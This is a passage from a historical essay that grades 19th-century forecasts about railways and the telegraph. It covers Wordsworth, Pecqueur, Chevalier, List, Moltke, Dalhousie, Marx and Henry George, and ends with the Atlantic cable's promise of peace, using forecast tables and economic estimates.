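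The Spectator reprinted much of that letter, which contained a commercial forecast and a social one. The commercial forecast was that the line would have little to carry. The district had no mines and few manufactures. For most of the year a single daily coach was enough, and even that survived only because it carried the mail.

Wordsworth based his social forecast on the argument that the love of mountain scenery was recent and that people had to learn it. Even men as well educated as the naturalist John Ray and the diarist John Evelyn had crossed the Alps without finding them beautiful. He concluded that a factory worker who came for a day would gain little, and would do better to walk in the fields near home with his family. He expected the railway to bring wrestling matches, horse races, boat races, and "pot-houses and beer-shops". In another passage, quoted by the website johndobson.info,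 he asked for protection from "cheap trains pouring out their hundreds at a time" beside the lake.

The Spectator replied that people who cannot describe a feeling may still have it, and that Londoners were notoriously enthusiastic about the countryside because they saw so little of it. It accused Wordsworth of wanting "preserves of poets, as there are of partridges". *The 1844 Railway issue (pro)*, on johndobson.info, reproduces verses in which the politician and poet Richard Monckton Milnes pointed out that Wordsworth's own poems had made people want to visit. *Songs from the Age of Steam* records that George Heald, an engineer on the line, also answered in verse. But The Spectator agreed with Wordsworth that wild country was becoming scarce, and that the nation should decide whether it was ready to lose the Lake District before anyone built there.

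The line received its Act in June 1845 and reached Windermere by April 1847, according to Songs from the Age of Steam. It ended four miles south of Ambleside, well short of what Wordsworth had feared. People had expected it to continue past his house to Grasmere and Keswick, and his nephew's 1851 memoir of him says that the first plan would have taken it further up the lake. According to the Spectator, his sonnet or the opposition of landowners had already persuaded the promoters to shorten the line. If so, his warning helped to prevent what it described, and the valleys beyond the terminus cannot be used to test his forecast.

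The memoir also reports that, as he had predicted, the line had not been lucrative, though four years is a short time to judge by. Visitors did arrive by the thousand on summer holidays, and a town grew up around the station. Nobody can measure whether they enjoyed the mountains in the way he thought proper. He was wrong to treat wrestling as an import, since the district already had its own famous style.

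Wordsworth had made a better forecast years earlier in his guide to the Lakes, where he expected the shores to "fall almost entirely into the possession of gentry". Lancashire manufacturers, who could now reach their businesses by train, built many of the large houses on Windermere. In the same guide he called the district "a sort of national property" in which everyone with an eye to perceive it had a right, a view that is hard to reconcile with the letters. *Wordsworth and Railways*, a scholarly reappraisal of the dispute, finds his views more complex than his critics allowed and sometimes contradictory. He did not object to railways in general, and in the 1830s he had written a sonnet praising steam.

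He also seems to have overestimated how long the sight of a railway would offend people. Thorne observes that early critics saw the works as great gashes in the land, but the lines soon seemed to belong there.

### Pecqueur's prize essay

Constantin Pecqueur, a French socialist, tried to work through the consequences of steam one after another, whereas Arnold and Wordsworth had each started from a single strong impression. The Academy of Moral and Political Sciences in Paris had set a competition on how the new engines and means of transport would affect the economy, civil life, society and the power of nations. Pecqueur's entry, published in two volumes in 1839 as *Économie sociale*, won the Academy's honours. According to Coste (2017), he had already left the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, who wanted experts in industry to organise society, and those of Charles Fourier, who wanted to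 found cooperative communities. He ended up a republican socialist for whom Christian values were central.

The essay reasons from machines to economic organisation and from there to morals:

1. Steam engines and railways cost too much for one small owner and work best on a large scale. They therefore draw capital into companies and workers into larger workshops.
2. Cheap transport widens markets, which gives large producers a further advantage over small ones and sets many more people travelling.
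3. People who work and travel together get used to one another. Local prejudices weaken, and so do differences of rank, because the same engine pulls rich and poor at the same speed.
4. Who gains depends on who owns the machines. If private capital keeps them, the concentration of wealth could leave workers dependent on a few owners, so Pecqueur wanted associations and the state to take a large part.

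The first two steps of Pecqueur's argument held up well. Railway companies became the largest businesses in France, and factories and joint-stock companies spread, though small workshops still employed a large share of French industrial workers at the end of the century. In the fourth step, Pecqueur made the benefits of railways depend on a political choice, which most railway forecasters failed to do.

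The third step failed because passengers on the same train did not have to sit together. Companies divided trains into first, second and third class, usually in closed compartments, and many stations had separate waiting rooms. In the early years a rich family could load its own carriage onto a flat wagon and travel inside it. A first-class passenger of 1850 may have had less contact with the poor than a coach passenger of 1820, when poorer travellers rode on the roof of the same coach. Karl Marx later made a similar forecast that railways would help dissolve caste in India.

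The divisions between passenger classes did become less harsh. The Midland Railway admitted third-class passengers to all its trains in 1872 and abolished second class in 1875, mainly to win business from its competitors. Conditions in third class improved greatly as other companies followed, but Britain kept a class called "third" until 1956. In an 1851 passage that The Peel Web reproduces, William Johnston called railways the most important event of the past quarter-century and thought they had changed "the habits of society". Habits had changed a great deal by then, though rank had changed much less.

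| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, about 1840: the end of "feudality" | Right in the long run | Far too strong for his own time | About forty years early | Not stated |
| Fear credited to Wellington: the poor will move about | Right about travel, wrong about disorder | No amount given | No date given | Not stated |
| Wordsworth, 1844: crowds will spoil Windermere and gain little | Right about crowds | Untested beyond the terminus | No date given | Workers gain little: doubtful |
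| Pecqueur, 1839: larger firms | Right | Too strong for French workshops | No date given | Depends on ownership: right |
| Pecqueur, 1839: shared travel will bring equality | Weakly right | Far too strong | No date given | Working people: right about travel, mostly wrong about rank |

### A railway system for peace

Observers forecast that railways would unite nations as well as social classes. Michel Chevalier, a young mining engineer, edited *Le Globe*, the newspaper of the Saint-Simonians. In early 1832, when many Frenchmen expected a European war, he published a plan in it called the *Système de la Méditerranée*. The Mediterranean had been a battlefield between East and West for thousands of years, and he wanted it to unite them. Railways would run inland from its main ports along the river valleys, steamships would connect the ports, and banks would finance the work.

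Chevalier believed a railway network would bring peace in two ways. Building it would give governments, bankers and workers a common project more profitable than war. Travel on it would then mix populations so thoroughly that the great nations of his day would seem no bigger than provinces. He imagined a traveller who left Le Havre early in the morning, had lunch in Paris and dinner in Lyon, and boarded a steamer at Toulon that same evening for Algiers or Alexandria.

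Much of the network was built. France had a continuous railway from Paris to Marseille by the mid-1850s, and the Suez Canal, which the Saint-Simonians had also promoted, opened in 1869. Journeys were slower than Chevalier had imagined, since in the 1860s the fastest trains took well over twelve hours from Paris to Marseille alone. In 1860 he negotiated a treaty that lowered tariffs between France and Britain, which helped bring about some of the trade he had forecast.

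The peace did not come, and in 1859 France went to war with Austria in Italy. Between April and July, French railways carried about 600,000 men and more than 120,000 horses. Over 200,000 of the men travelled towards the Alps and the Mediterranean ports, on the route of Chevalier's imaginary traveller. Chevalier had correctly predicted that people would cross France in a day or so, but he had assumed they would be going to trade, build or look around, and his plan included nothing to stop a government from using the same trains to move soldiers.

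### List and German unity

Friedrich List, a German economist, expected railways to be useful in both peace and war. He had helped to build a coal railway in Pennsylvania while in political exile. After his return, he published a pamphlet in Leipzig in 1833 with a map of a national railway network. Germany was then a loose confederation of 39 states and had no steam railway. Many of the main lines built by the 1850s followed his map closely.

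List thought that the German customs union, which began in 1834, would be of little use if goods could not move cheaply, and that railways would earn little if every border had a customs post. Together they would create a national market and a common interest in defending it. He also argued that Germany, with possible enemies on several sides, had more to gain than other countries from moving troops quickly between frontiers. He thought this would make Germany so hard to invade that wars would become rarer. He added that Germans had no real choice, since every mile of railway a neighbour built first would put them at a disadvantage.

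He was right about the market. German railways grew from about 300 miles in 1840 to roughly 12,000 in 1870, and heavy industry grew with them. Germany also united politically in 1871, but not in the way he described. When Prussia fought Austria for the leadership of Germany in 1866, most of Prussia's larger partners in the customs union, including Bavaria, Saxony and Hanover, sided with Austria. Thirty years of shared trade had not given them enough common interest to prevent the war, and the Prussian army settled who would lead Germany.

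The wish for German unity was also older than the railway, though railways may have made that unity quicker and firmer. In his *Letter to Sir C. Pasley*, written in 1811 to an army engineer who later became Britain's chief railway inspector, Wordsworth hoped to see the barriers between Prussians, Hanoverians and other Germans dissolved. He thought that "the smaller states must disappear" and merge into nations that shared a language. He based this forecast on language and the war against Napoleon.

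### How to move an army

Karl Eduard Pönitz, a Saxon army officer, worked out the military side in more detail. His 1842 book treated railways as lines of operation, the routes along which an army moves and receives supplies. He proposed a network that would let the German states concentrate troops against France in the west or Russia in the east, and move them between the two fronts. A French translation soon followed, and French readers took it as a warning.

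Some officers doubted that trains could move an army faster than its own feet. The doubt was reasonable, because an army is limited by the number of trains a line can handle as well as by their speed:

time by rail = (trains needed ÷ trains a day) + length of the journey

A hypothetical corps of 30,000 men, with its horses and guns, would fill 96 trains. Twelve trains a day can leave on a single line, and soldiers march 15 miles a day.

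- Over 60 miles, the corps arrives on foot in 4 days, but loading and sending the trains takes 8.
- Over 400 miles, the march takes about 27 days. The railway takes 8 days plus one for the journey, or 9 in all.
- With two separate lines, the railway needs only 4 days plus one, or 5.

Fast engines therefore mattered less than long distances, several parallel lines and a staff that could load trains on schedule. The lines and staff took time to develop. In 1850 Austria needed nearly four weeks to move about 75,000 men towards its northern frontier by train, hardly faster than they could have marched.

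Helmuth von Moltke, a Prussian staff officer, learned about railways by investing his savings in the line between Berlin and Hamburg and sitting on its board. In 1841 he openly declared his belief in a general European peace, partly because war was becoming too expensive. Two years later he published an essay on how to choose a railway's route, much of it about gradients, costs and traffic, although he also saw the military value of railways. In the early 1840s, he therefore held both the peaceful forecast and the military one. By 1880, after winning two wars with the help of railways, he was calling perpetual peace a dream, "and not even a beautiful one".

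### 1866, 1870 and 1914

Moltke became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and made railway timetables part of its regular work. In 1866 he had five lines leading towards the Austrian and Saxon frontiers, while Austria had one. He calculated that Prussia could assemble its army in 25 days and Austria in 45. Prussian trains carried 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the frontier in 21 days. Prussia occupied most of Saxony in the first few days of the war and won it within weeks. Pönitz, who had died in 1858, had planned a railway network to protect the German states from foreigners, but the first great German success with railways came in this war against Austria and his own state, Saxony.

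The Prussian army lost the advantage of the railways once its troops marched beyond them into Bohemia. Supplies piled up behind the troops on crowded lines while the soldiers lived off the land.

In 1870 the Germans sent about 460,000 men to the French frontier in 18 days. France's railways were at least as good, and its companies ran plenty of trains, but the army had no proper plan for using them. Regiments left for the frontier before their reservists and equipment had joined them, and some men crossed France to reach a depot and then crossed it again to find their unit. Pönitz's emphasis on the lines themselves would not have led anyone to expect such different results from similar technology.

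By 1914 every large army on the Continent had copied the Prussian methods. Germany moved around three million men in some 11,000 trains in about two weeks. On August 1 the Kaiser asked whether the whole army could face east instead of west, and Moltke's nephew, by then chief of staff, replied that the army could not improvise such a change. Historians still argue about whether he was right. Each government feared mobilising even a few days late, which made it harder for diplomats to delay a war once mobilisation had begun.

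List had expected railways to favour the defender, and in 1914 they finally did. The French moved troops by train from their eastern frontier to the Paris region in time to stop the Germans on the Marne. On the western front, for most of the next four years, defenders could bring up reserves by rail faster than attackers could advance on foot across broken ground. List was wrong to think this advantage would discourage war. It prolonged the fighting and contributed to the deaths of millions of soldiers.

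| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevalier, 1832: railways will bring lasting peace | Right about travel and trade, wrong about peace | Wrong | No date given | All nations: right about trade only |
| List, from 1833: a national market and German unity | Right | Right about the market, too strong about shared interests | No date given | Germans in general: Prussia gained most |
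| List, 1830s: stronger defence will make war rarer | Right about defence, wrong about war | No amount given | Defence proved stronger only in 1914 | Germany: right in 1870, wrong in 1914 |
| Pönitz, 1842: railways will speed up the concentration of armies | Right | Right over long distances | No date given, though it took over twenty years | The German states together: wrong in 1866, right in 1870 |

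The 43 years from 1871 to 1914, when the great powers of Europe did not fight one another and traded more than ever, are weak evidence that railways kept the peace. The same powers had also avoided war among themselves for 39 years after 1815, and for much of that time the Continent had almost no railways. The comparison is crude, since the two periods differed in many other ways. Even after the wars of 1859 and 1866, people promised that the telegraph would bring peace.

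## Railway forecasts for India in 1853 and California in 1868

While Europeans debated whether railways would prevent wars, British officials in India openly wanted them to move troops. India and California both had poor inland transport, so forecasters could expect larger changes there than in England, where canals already carried the heavy goods. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general of India, wrote a long official minute on railways in April 1853, the month the country's first passenger line opened. That August the *New-York Daily Tribune* printed Karl Marx's *The Future Results of British Rule in India*. In 1868, a few months before trains could cross North America, the San Francisco journalist Henry George published *What the Railroad Will Bring Us*.

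### Dalhousie's list of uses

Dalhousie had dealt with railway policy at the Board of Trade in London during the Railway Mania before he proposed trunk lines between India's main provincial capitals. He said the lines would help move troops, carry crops to market and attract British capital. In his final official minute, in 1856, he called railways, the telegraph and uniform postage "three great engines of social improvement". *The Utilitarianism of Dalhousie and the Material Improvement of India* (2008) traces this outlook to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

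His most precise claim was that the government would be able to bring its main military strength to any point "in as many days as it would now require months", roughly a thirtyfold gain in speed. Donaldson (2018), in *Railroads of the Raj*, reports that bullock carts covered 20 to 30 kilometres a day on good roads and trains up to 600, a gain of 20 to 30 times. A large army would have gained less, because it needed many trains. When much of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857, India had only about 300 miles of railway, too few to test the claim fairly. Companies finished the trunk lines by 1869.

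Marx quoted an officer who thought that moving troops faster by rail would let the government keep fewer soldiers. The number of Indian soldiers did fall, from about 233,000 in the mid-1850s to fewer than 150,000, but mainly because the British no longer trusted them after the rebellion. The government brought in more British soldiers, who were more expensive, and the army's total cost rose.

Dalhousie also expected railways to open the interior to trade. In an 1850 memorial quoted in a UK Parliament debate, the merchants of Bombay had told him that valuable crops were "often left to perish" for lack of transport and a market. He thought inland districts would sell these crops, especially cotton, to England and buy British goods in return. He called the benefits "beyond all present calculation" and gave no figure to check.

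### A riskless way to invest

Dalhousie thought India depended too much on its government and hoped that railways would bring in English capital and private enterprise. By 1879 investors had put about £98 million into Indian railways. But the government had promised most of them a return of about 5 percent a year, whatever the lines earned, and Indian taxpayers made up any shortfall.

Suppose a company spends £1 million on a line that makes a profit of £30,000 a year. Its shareholders are due £50,000, so the treasury pays the remaining £20,000. If the company wastes another £1 million on the same line, the shareholders are due £100,000 and the treasury pays £70,000. The shareholders lose nothing, so they have little reason to object to the waste. William Massey, a former finance minister of the Indian government, told a parliamentary committee in 1872 that guaranteed investors did not care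 whether their money built a railway or went into the Hooghly river.

India's chief engineer, Major Kennedy, had warned Dalhousie that building would be extremely expensive. He wanted lines that followed rivers and the coast, where the slopes were gentle, but Dalhousie preferred direct routes. By 1869 Kennedy's high cost estimates had proved, if anything, too low. The railways cost the Indian treasury more than they paid it until about 1900. Dalhousie had been right that British money would come, but it came as something close to a government loan, and he had not expected the cost to be so high.

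### How much richer did India get?

India's exports rose from less than £14 million in 1848 to more than £23 million in 1856, when the country still had hardly any railways. Trade would therefore have grown somewhat without them, so a simple comparison of trade before and after they were built would overstate their effect.

Donaldson first measured the cost of trade. No account book recorded all of a trader's costs, which included delay and theft as well as freight charges, so he inferred them from the price of salt. In northern India each kind of salt came from one place, such as Sambhar Lake, and officials recorded its price in many districts. If Sambhar salt sold for four rupees at the lake and five in a distant market, getting the salt there cost about one rupee.

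Using prices of six kinds of salt in 133 districts from 1861 to 1930, he estimated that moving goods one kilometre by road cost as much as moving them 2.4 kilometres by rail. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.75 to 10. He combined road, river, sea and rail into a single "effective distance", measured in kilometres of railway, and found that

price at the market ÷ price at the source ∝ (effective distance)^0.169

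If a railway replaces a road of the same length, the effective distance falls to 42 percent of what it was, and the price at the market falls by about 14 percent. Donaldson estimated that each 1 percent cut in effective distance raised trade between two places by about 1.6 percent. At that rate, switching from road to rail would make trade between them about four times as large, if nothing else changed.

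He then compared farm incomes in 192 districts before and after they got a railway, between 1870 and 1930. The arrival of a line raised real agricultural income per acre by about 16 percent, and cheaper trade explained roughly half of the gain. This was a large gain for India, where average income per acre grew by only 35 percent over the whole 60 years.

Officials might have sent railways to districts that were about to prosper anyway. To check this, Donaldson looked at more than 40,000 kilometres of line that officials had planned but never built. John Lawrence, who had 26 years' experience of governing in India, drew up a thirty-year plan in 1868, which his successor cancelled to save money. The districts on Lawrence's cancelled lines did no better than others. This makes it more likely that railways caused the 16 percent gain. It also suggests that Lawrence, despite his experience, either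 could not tell which districts would grow or chose routes for other reasons.

The commercial part of Dalhousie's forecast was therefore right, though the gains were uneven. In an earlier version of *Railroads of the Raj*, Donaldson (2010) reported that a new line harmed neighbouring districts without one, so the gain to the whole country was probably smaller than 16 percent. Income per acre does not measure how landlords, tenants and tax collectors divided the money.

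### Railways and famine

Marx expected railways to end India's local famines. He cited evidence from 1848 that grain selling for 6 to 8 shillings a quarter in Khandesh cost 64 to 70 shillings in Poona. People were dying in the streets there because carts could not get through on the clay roads. This was good reason to expect that trains carrying grain would save lives. However, Marx put more emphasis on irrigation, because he thought builders could turn the pits dug for embankments into reservoirs and carry water along the lines. Irrigation spread slowly, from 12 percent of cultivated land in 1885 to 19 percent in 1930.

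Mohandas Gandhi later argued that railways had made famine more frequent, because farmers sold their grain and merchants sent it wherever the price was highest. Both arguments have some merit. Suppose a drought halves a farmer's harvest from 100 bags of grain to 50, at a normal price of one rupee a bag. In an isolated village the price might double, so the farmer's crop would still be worth 100 rupees, but a weaver on a fixed wage could buy only half as much food. With a railway, grain would come in from elsewhere and the price would stay at one rupee. The weaver would eat as usual, but the farmer's crop would be worth only 50 rupees. In a good year, the same railway would carry away grain that the village might have stored.

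Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested the two views in 125 districts under direct British rule. They scored each district for every year from 1875 to 1919 on a scale of 0 (normal conditions) to 3 (severe famine). In districts without a railway, low rainfall made famine much more likely. Once a railway arrived, the estimated effect of rainfall fell by about five-sixths. Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, found that railways similarly weakened the effect of rainfall on death rates. Farmers' money incomes became more dependent on rainfall, as in the example, but their real incomes became less dependent on it because food prices were much steadier.

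The famine scores come from a historian's reading of colonial officials' reports, and the government was also improving its relief rules during these years, so railways may have reduced famine somewhat less than the estimates suggest. But the evidence is clearly against Gandhi's view that they made famine worse on the whole. Marx was right that railways would reduce famine, but the change took a long time. Famines killed at least 15 million people in India between the 1860s and 1906, many of them in the late 1890s, when the country had more than 15,000 miles of railway. After 1906 peacetime famine largely ceased. The Bengal famine of 1943 happened during wartime, when the army was using many of the trains.

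### From workshops to caste

Marx knew that British manufacturers wanted Indian railways mainly for cheap cotton, but he thought the lines would do far more than their backers intended. A large network needs workshops to keep it running, and he argued that in a country with coal and iron, machinery would spread from these workshops to industries unconnected with railways. He expected factory work to break up India's hereditary occupations and, with them, the caste system he thought they supported.

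The workshops did appear. The one at Jamalpur, in eastern India, opened in 1862 and trained large numbers of mechanics. But industry spread much less than Marx expected. Donaldson cites an estimate that factories produced only 1.6 percent of India's national income in 1900, compared with 66 percent for agriculture. Bombay had cotton mills from the 1850s, but the country's first large steelworks did not make steel until 1912. Indian workshops built only about 700 locomotives before independence, while British firms supplied well over 10,000.

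Marx wrongly assumed that a railway must rely on local industry. Steamships could bring a locomotive from Glasgow fairly cheaply, and the directors in London ordered from firms they knew. The guarantee gave them little reason to look for a cheaper supplier.

Caste proved even more durable. People of different castes sat close together in third-class carriages, but there were too few factory jobs to break up the old occupations, and foremen often hired from their own caste or village. Donaldson quotes a Madras newspaper report of 1878 about a Chetty, a member of a trading caste, who now took the train to inspect goods himself and so no longer had to trust anyone, "not even his own brother". The train had changed how he did business, but he was still in his caste's trade. Cheap travel also led few people to move away for good. Some economists attribute this partly to the help that caste members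 gave one another in bad times, which a migrant risked losing. In a national survey of 2011–12, only about one Indian marriage in twenty was between people of different castes.

Marx also said that the travel time between England and India would soon fall to eight days. Trains and steamships were never that fast. In 1929 an air service from London reached Karachi in seven days.

Marx was more perceptive about who would benefit from the railways. He wrote that Indians would not "reap the fruits" until British workers took power in Britain or Indians threw off British rule. He was too pessimistic about farming, but the guaranteed returns to investors and the imported locomotives both show how British control affected who gained.

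### George and the price of land

George, like most Californians, expected the railway to bring growth, but he asked who would benefit. He reported that land in some parts of the state had risen from one dollar an acre to fifteen in a year. Speculators had bought it in expectation of the railway.

At a dollar an acre, a man earning $2 a day could buy a 160-acre farm with 80 days' wages. At $15 an acre, he needed 1,200 days' wages. George argued that many people who would have worked for themselves would have to work for someone else, and that competition among them would push wages down. He concluded that the railway would benefit those who already had land, mines or an established business, and make those with only their labour poorer.

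The line opened in May 1869 and at first disappointed almost everyone. Goods from the eastern states undercut San Francisco's merchants and manufacturers, and speculators in city lots lost money. In the longer run, George was right that land values would rise. The census value of an acre of Californian farmland rose from roughly $10 in 1870 to more than $30 in 1890, although irrigation and the switch from wheat to fruit also contributed.

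George was only partly right about labour. Money wages fell during the depression of the 1870s, and in 1877 crowds in San Francisco attacked Chinese residents, whom they blamed for unemployment. Interest rates also fell, as he had predicted. But the price of goods fell too, and at the end of the century Californian workers still earned more than those in the east. Labourers were often poorer in 1878 than they had been in 1868, but by 1898 they usually were not.

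It is hard to say how much more unequal California became, because the federal census stopped recording people's wealth after 1870. But the very rich men George had predicted did appear. Three of the four main owners of the Central Pacific Railroad built huge houses on Nob Hill in San Francisco during the 1870s.

George's best forecast was about the political power of that company. He warned that once its line reached Salt Lake, it would control more capital than the eastern railways that "manage legislatures as they manage their workshops". Its owners also acquired the Southern Pacific, which became the name of the combined business, and by the 1880s they controlled most of California's railway mileage. Letters made public in an 1883 lawsuit show Collis Huntington, one of the owners, discussing payments to influence legislation. In 1910 Hiram Johnson was elected governor on a promise to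 drive the Southern Pacific out of politics. The historian Richard Orsi argues in *Sunset Limited* (2005) that the company also did a lot for farming and irrigation and that its enemies exaggerated its power, but George still correctly identified the state's main political quarrel for the next four decades.

He soon joined the quarrel. In 1871 he published *The Subsidy Question and the Democratic Party*, which defended a governor who had ended state subsidies for railways, and *Our Land and our Land Policy*, in which he complained that people cited the enormous size of the public domain whenever a new railway company wanted land from it. His 1879 book *Progress and Poverty* turned the argument about land into a general theory and made him famous.

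### Were the transcontinental lines too early?

George expected the whole country west of Omaha to fill with people faster than any region had before. California's population rose from about 560,000 in 1870 to nearly 1.5 million in 1900. But Nevada, which the first transcontinental railway crossed, lost about a third of its people between 1880 and 1900 as its silver mines declined.

The historian Richard White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that companies built the transcontinental lines long before there was enough traffic for them, and built them badly. Federal loans and land grants let promoters start with little of their own money. They then paid themselves through construction companies they owned, so they could make a fortune even if the railway did not. Several of the companies went bankrupt in the 1890s. White also counts harms that do not appear in company accounts, such as the seizure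 of Native American land and the ruin of settlers who tried to farm dry plains. He thinks the country would have done better to build later and more slowly.

Robert Fogel had reached a more favourable conclusion in 1960. He estimated that the Union Pacific, the eastern half of the first line, returned about 30 percent a year to society in the 1870s, well above what its investors earned. But Fogel compared the railway with no railway, as the later market-access estimates do, while White compares it with one built later. White's case is more persuasive for the lines of the 1880s, which often competed for the same thin traffic, than for the first line. George took the railway's completion for granted and worked out what would follow, without considering whether it was coming too early.

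### Whitney and the trade of Asia

Asa Whitney, a New York merchant who had made his money in China, wanted the railway for a different reason. He expected it to carry the trade between Europe and Asia across America, which would put the United States at the centre of world commerce. In 1845 he asked Congress for a strip of land 60 miles wide from Lake Michigan to the Pacific, which he would sell to settlers to pay for a line along it.

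Congress refused, although it later used land grants to help pay for railways. The Asian trade never became more than a small part of the railways' business. Some tea and silk crossed the continent by train because they were valuable enough to justify the expense. But sending most goods from China to London by this route would have meant paying for about 3,000 miles of rail freight and two transfers between ship and train. The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, six months after the railway, and let steamships make the whole journey without unloading.

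Whitney could hardly have known in 1845 that the canal would succeed, but he knew that ships were cheaper than trains over long distances. George, writing when the canal was nearly finished, expected it to divert "the commerce of half the world", but still thought the railway would matter more because of its effect on the land it crossed. His was a much better guess than Whitney's about where the railway's traffic would come from.

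### Three ways to forecast

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalhousie, 1853: more trade with the interior | Right | No amount given | No date given | Traders and growers: right, though he overlooked taxpayers |
| Dalhousie, 1853: troops will move in days instead of months | Right | Nearly right | No date given | The government: right |
| Dalhousie, 1853: English capital and enterprise | Right about capital, mostly wrong about enterprise | No amount given | No date given | India: doubtful, because of the guarantee |
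| Marx, 1853: railways will avert famine | Right | Right in peacetime | No date given, though it took half a century | Villagers: right |
| Marx, 1853: modern industry | Right | Far too strong | No date given | Indians only after a change of power: partly right |
| Marx, 1853: the end of caste | Weakly right | Far too strong | No date given | Not stated |
| George, 1868: dearer land | Right | No amount given | Late, after an early slump | Landowners: right |
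| George, 1868: lower wages | Right at first | Too strong | Right for the 1870s | Labourers lose: wrong in the long run |
| George, 1868: a railway company will dominate politics | Right | No amount given | Right | A few owners: right |
| Whitney, 1845: Asian trade will cross America | Weakly right | Far too high | No date given | The United States as carrier: mostly wrong |

As an administrator, Dalhousie listed uses for the railway, and his forecast for each depended on only one or two steps. For example, if crops were rotting for want of carts, trains would help to sell them. Because the uses were separate, an error about enterprise did not affect his forecast about troops. But such a list omits costs, and Dalhousie left the taxpayer with most of the risk.

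Marx applied to India a general law that machinery transforms the society that adopts it, and each of his conclusions about industry and caste depended on the one before. Even if each of his four steps, from workshops to the end of caste, had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, all four together had only a 24 percent chance of happening. His early steps proved more accurate than his later ones, as Pecqueur's had in France. His most accurate forecast was about famine, for which he had prices from two towns.

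George expected much of the gain from the railway to go to California's landowners, because everyone would need land and its supply was fixed, while trains could bring in more workers and capital. This reasoning let him predict who would gain, which Dalhousie had hardly considered, and it worked well for farmland. Donaldson and Hornbeck relied on similar reasoning when they used land values to measure the effect of American railways.

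Henry George's reasoning failed when he applied it to San Francisco. He believed that the city had the only good harbour on a thousand miles of coast, so the whole region's business would have to go there. He wrote that people then in their prime would live to see it become the second city on the continent, or perhaps the first. He noticed that railways would make up for California's lack of navigable rivers, but not that they could also make up for a poor harbour. The Southern Pacific reached Los Angeles in 1876, and in 1899 the federal government began building a breakwater to give that city a proper port. By 1920 Los Angeles had more people than San Francisco.

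## The Atlantic cable and the promise of peace

The French editor Michel Chevalier had expected railways to bring peace by giving nations a common project and mixing their populations. People who expected peace from the telegraph usually argued more simply that governments would be able to explain themselves before fighting began. They made this argument most often about undersea cables.

### From the Channel to Newfoundland

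On August 31, 1850, *The Times* welcomed a new telegraph wire under the English Channel. It predicted that the wire would unite Britain and France "so closely in community of interests" that they would work together to keep the peace of the world (quoted in Bektaş 2011, *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph*). The wire had already failed, after about a day, but a better one followed in 1851. Britain and France did work together in 1854, but in a war against Russia in the Crimea.

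At a dinner in his honour in London in October 1856, Samuel Morse said the telegraph would "bind all nations of the earth" and annex America to Europe without making any nation jealous. He adapted the United States motto, *E pluribus unum* ("out of many, one"), to *E omnibus unum* ("out of all, one") for the telegraph, and looked forward to "an universal union". He added that nations had a duty to put selfishness aside and help the network grow. Morse had his own interest in that growth, because he was helping the businessman Cyrus Field win British support for an Atlantic cable.

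Lord Carlisle, the British government's chief representative in Ireland, spoke on Valentia Island in August 1857 as ships prepared to lay the first Atlantic cable from there. He invited his listeners to pledge "eternal peace between the Old World and the New", and asked what excuse there could be for war when a "disarming message" could cross the ocean faster than lightning. The Indian Rebellion had by then been under way for nearly three months. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) reports that news of the rebellion had taken forty days to reach London and that British commanders in India were using the telegraph to crush it.

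When the Atlantic cable reached Newfoundland on August 5, 1858, *The Times* announced that "the Atlantic is dried up" and that the cable had half undone the Declaration of Independence. The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001) reprints these lines. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, who published a history of the telegraph in 1858, thought it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist".

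Many American clergymen preached on the cable. Joseph Copp preached that Sunday in Chelsea, Massachusetts, on a line from the Book of Job, "The hand of the Lord hath wrought this". Cortlandt Van Rensselaer addressed a celebration in Burlington, New Jersey, on September 1, the day the cable stopped working. Four days later, William Sprague gave thanks for it in Albany in *A Sermon on the Completion of the Atlantic Telegraph*.

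### Gannett's sermon

Ezra Stiles Gannett was a Unitarian minister in Boston for 47 years, according to his son's memoir, *Ezra Stiles Gannett*. On August 8, 1858, eight days before Queen Victoria's message crossed the ocean, he preached a sermon that two congregations then asked to have printed. In *The Atlantic telegraph*, he argued that faster news would make the public better educated, and that this would lead to the unity of mankind.

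He said that newspapers had been society's chief educators for fifty years and would now share that role with the telegraph, which would bring facts and opinions sooner. Others had compared the coming world to a whispering gallery, but he preferred to call it "a great assembly, where every one will see and hear every one else". He admitted that so much news might overexcite people, but trusted society to adapt.

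He expected the most remarkable effect to be "the approach to a practical unity of the human race". He wrote that nations had lived as if on separate planets, citing China and the interior of Africa. He considered the telegraph no more British than American and thought no government could monopolise it. He concluded that "men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another".

Gannett was more careful about religion than about peace. Unlike many people, he doubted that the cable would strengthen faith, because learning and freedom had often failed to make people virtuous. He warned that people commonly mistake having the means to an end for achieving it. He did not apply this warning to peace, where it was just as relevant.

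His forecast failed first in his own country. The American North and South went to war in April 1861, even though telegraph lines had connected their main cities since the late 1840s and allowed merchants, editors and politicians on both sides to exchange messages daily.

### Misunderstanding as the cause of war

Carlisle, Gannett and Briggs all made much the same argument. They reasoned that wars begin because nations misunderstand one another, and that misunderstandings last because news is slow, so faster news should prevent wars.

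The War of 1812 was their best evidence. That June, the British government announced that it was withdrawing its restrictions on neutral trade, one of America's main grievances, but Congress declared war two days later, before the news could cross the Atlantic. The war's bloodiest battle, at New Orleans, took place in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty. A cable would almost certainly have prevented that battle. It might not have prevented the war, because President Madison learned of the British concession within about two months and kept fighting over another grievance, the Royal Navy's seizure of sailors from American ships.

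The argument also does not account for wars between governments that understand each other but want the same territory. A faster line does not make messages more honest either, since a government can telegraph a threat or a lie as easily as an explanation.

The American writer Henry David Thoreau had made a broader objection in *Walden* (1854), where he called such inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". Americans were hurrying to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas, he wrote, though the two states might have "nothing important to communicate". He expected the first news through a tunnel under the Atlantic to be that Princess Adelaide had whooping cough.

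Thoreau underestimated how useful telegraph messages would be. One of the few hundred that crossed the Atlantic in 1858 cancelled an order for two British regiments to leave Canada, which saved the government about £50,000. But he was right that sending messages faster does not change what the senders want. Maine and Texas, the states he used as his example in *Walden*, were on opposite sides of the Civil War seven years after the book appeared.

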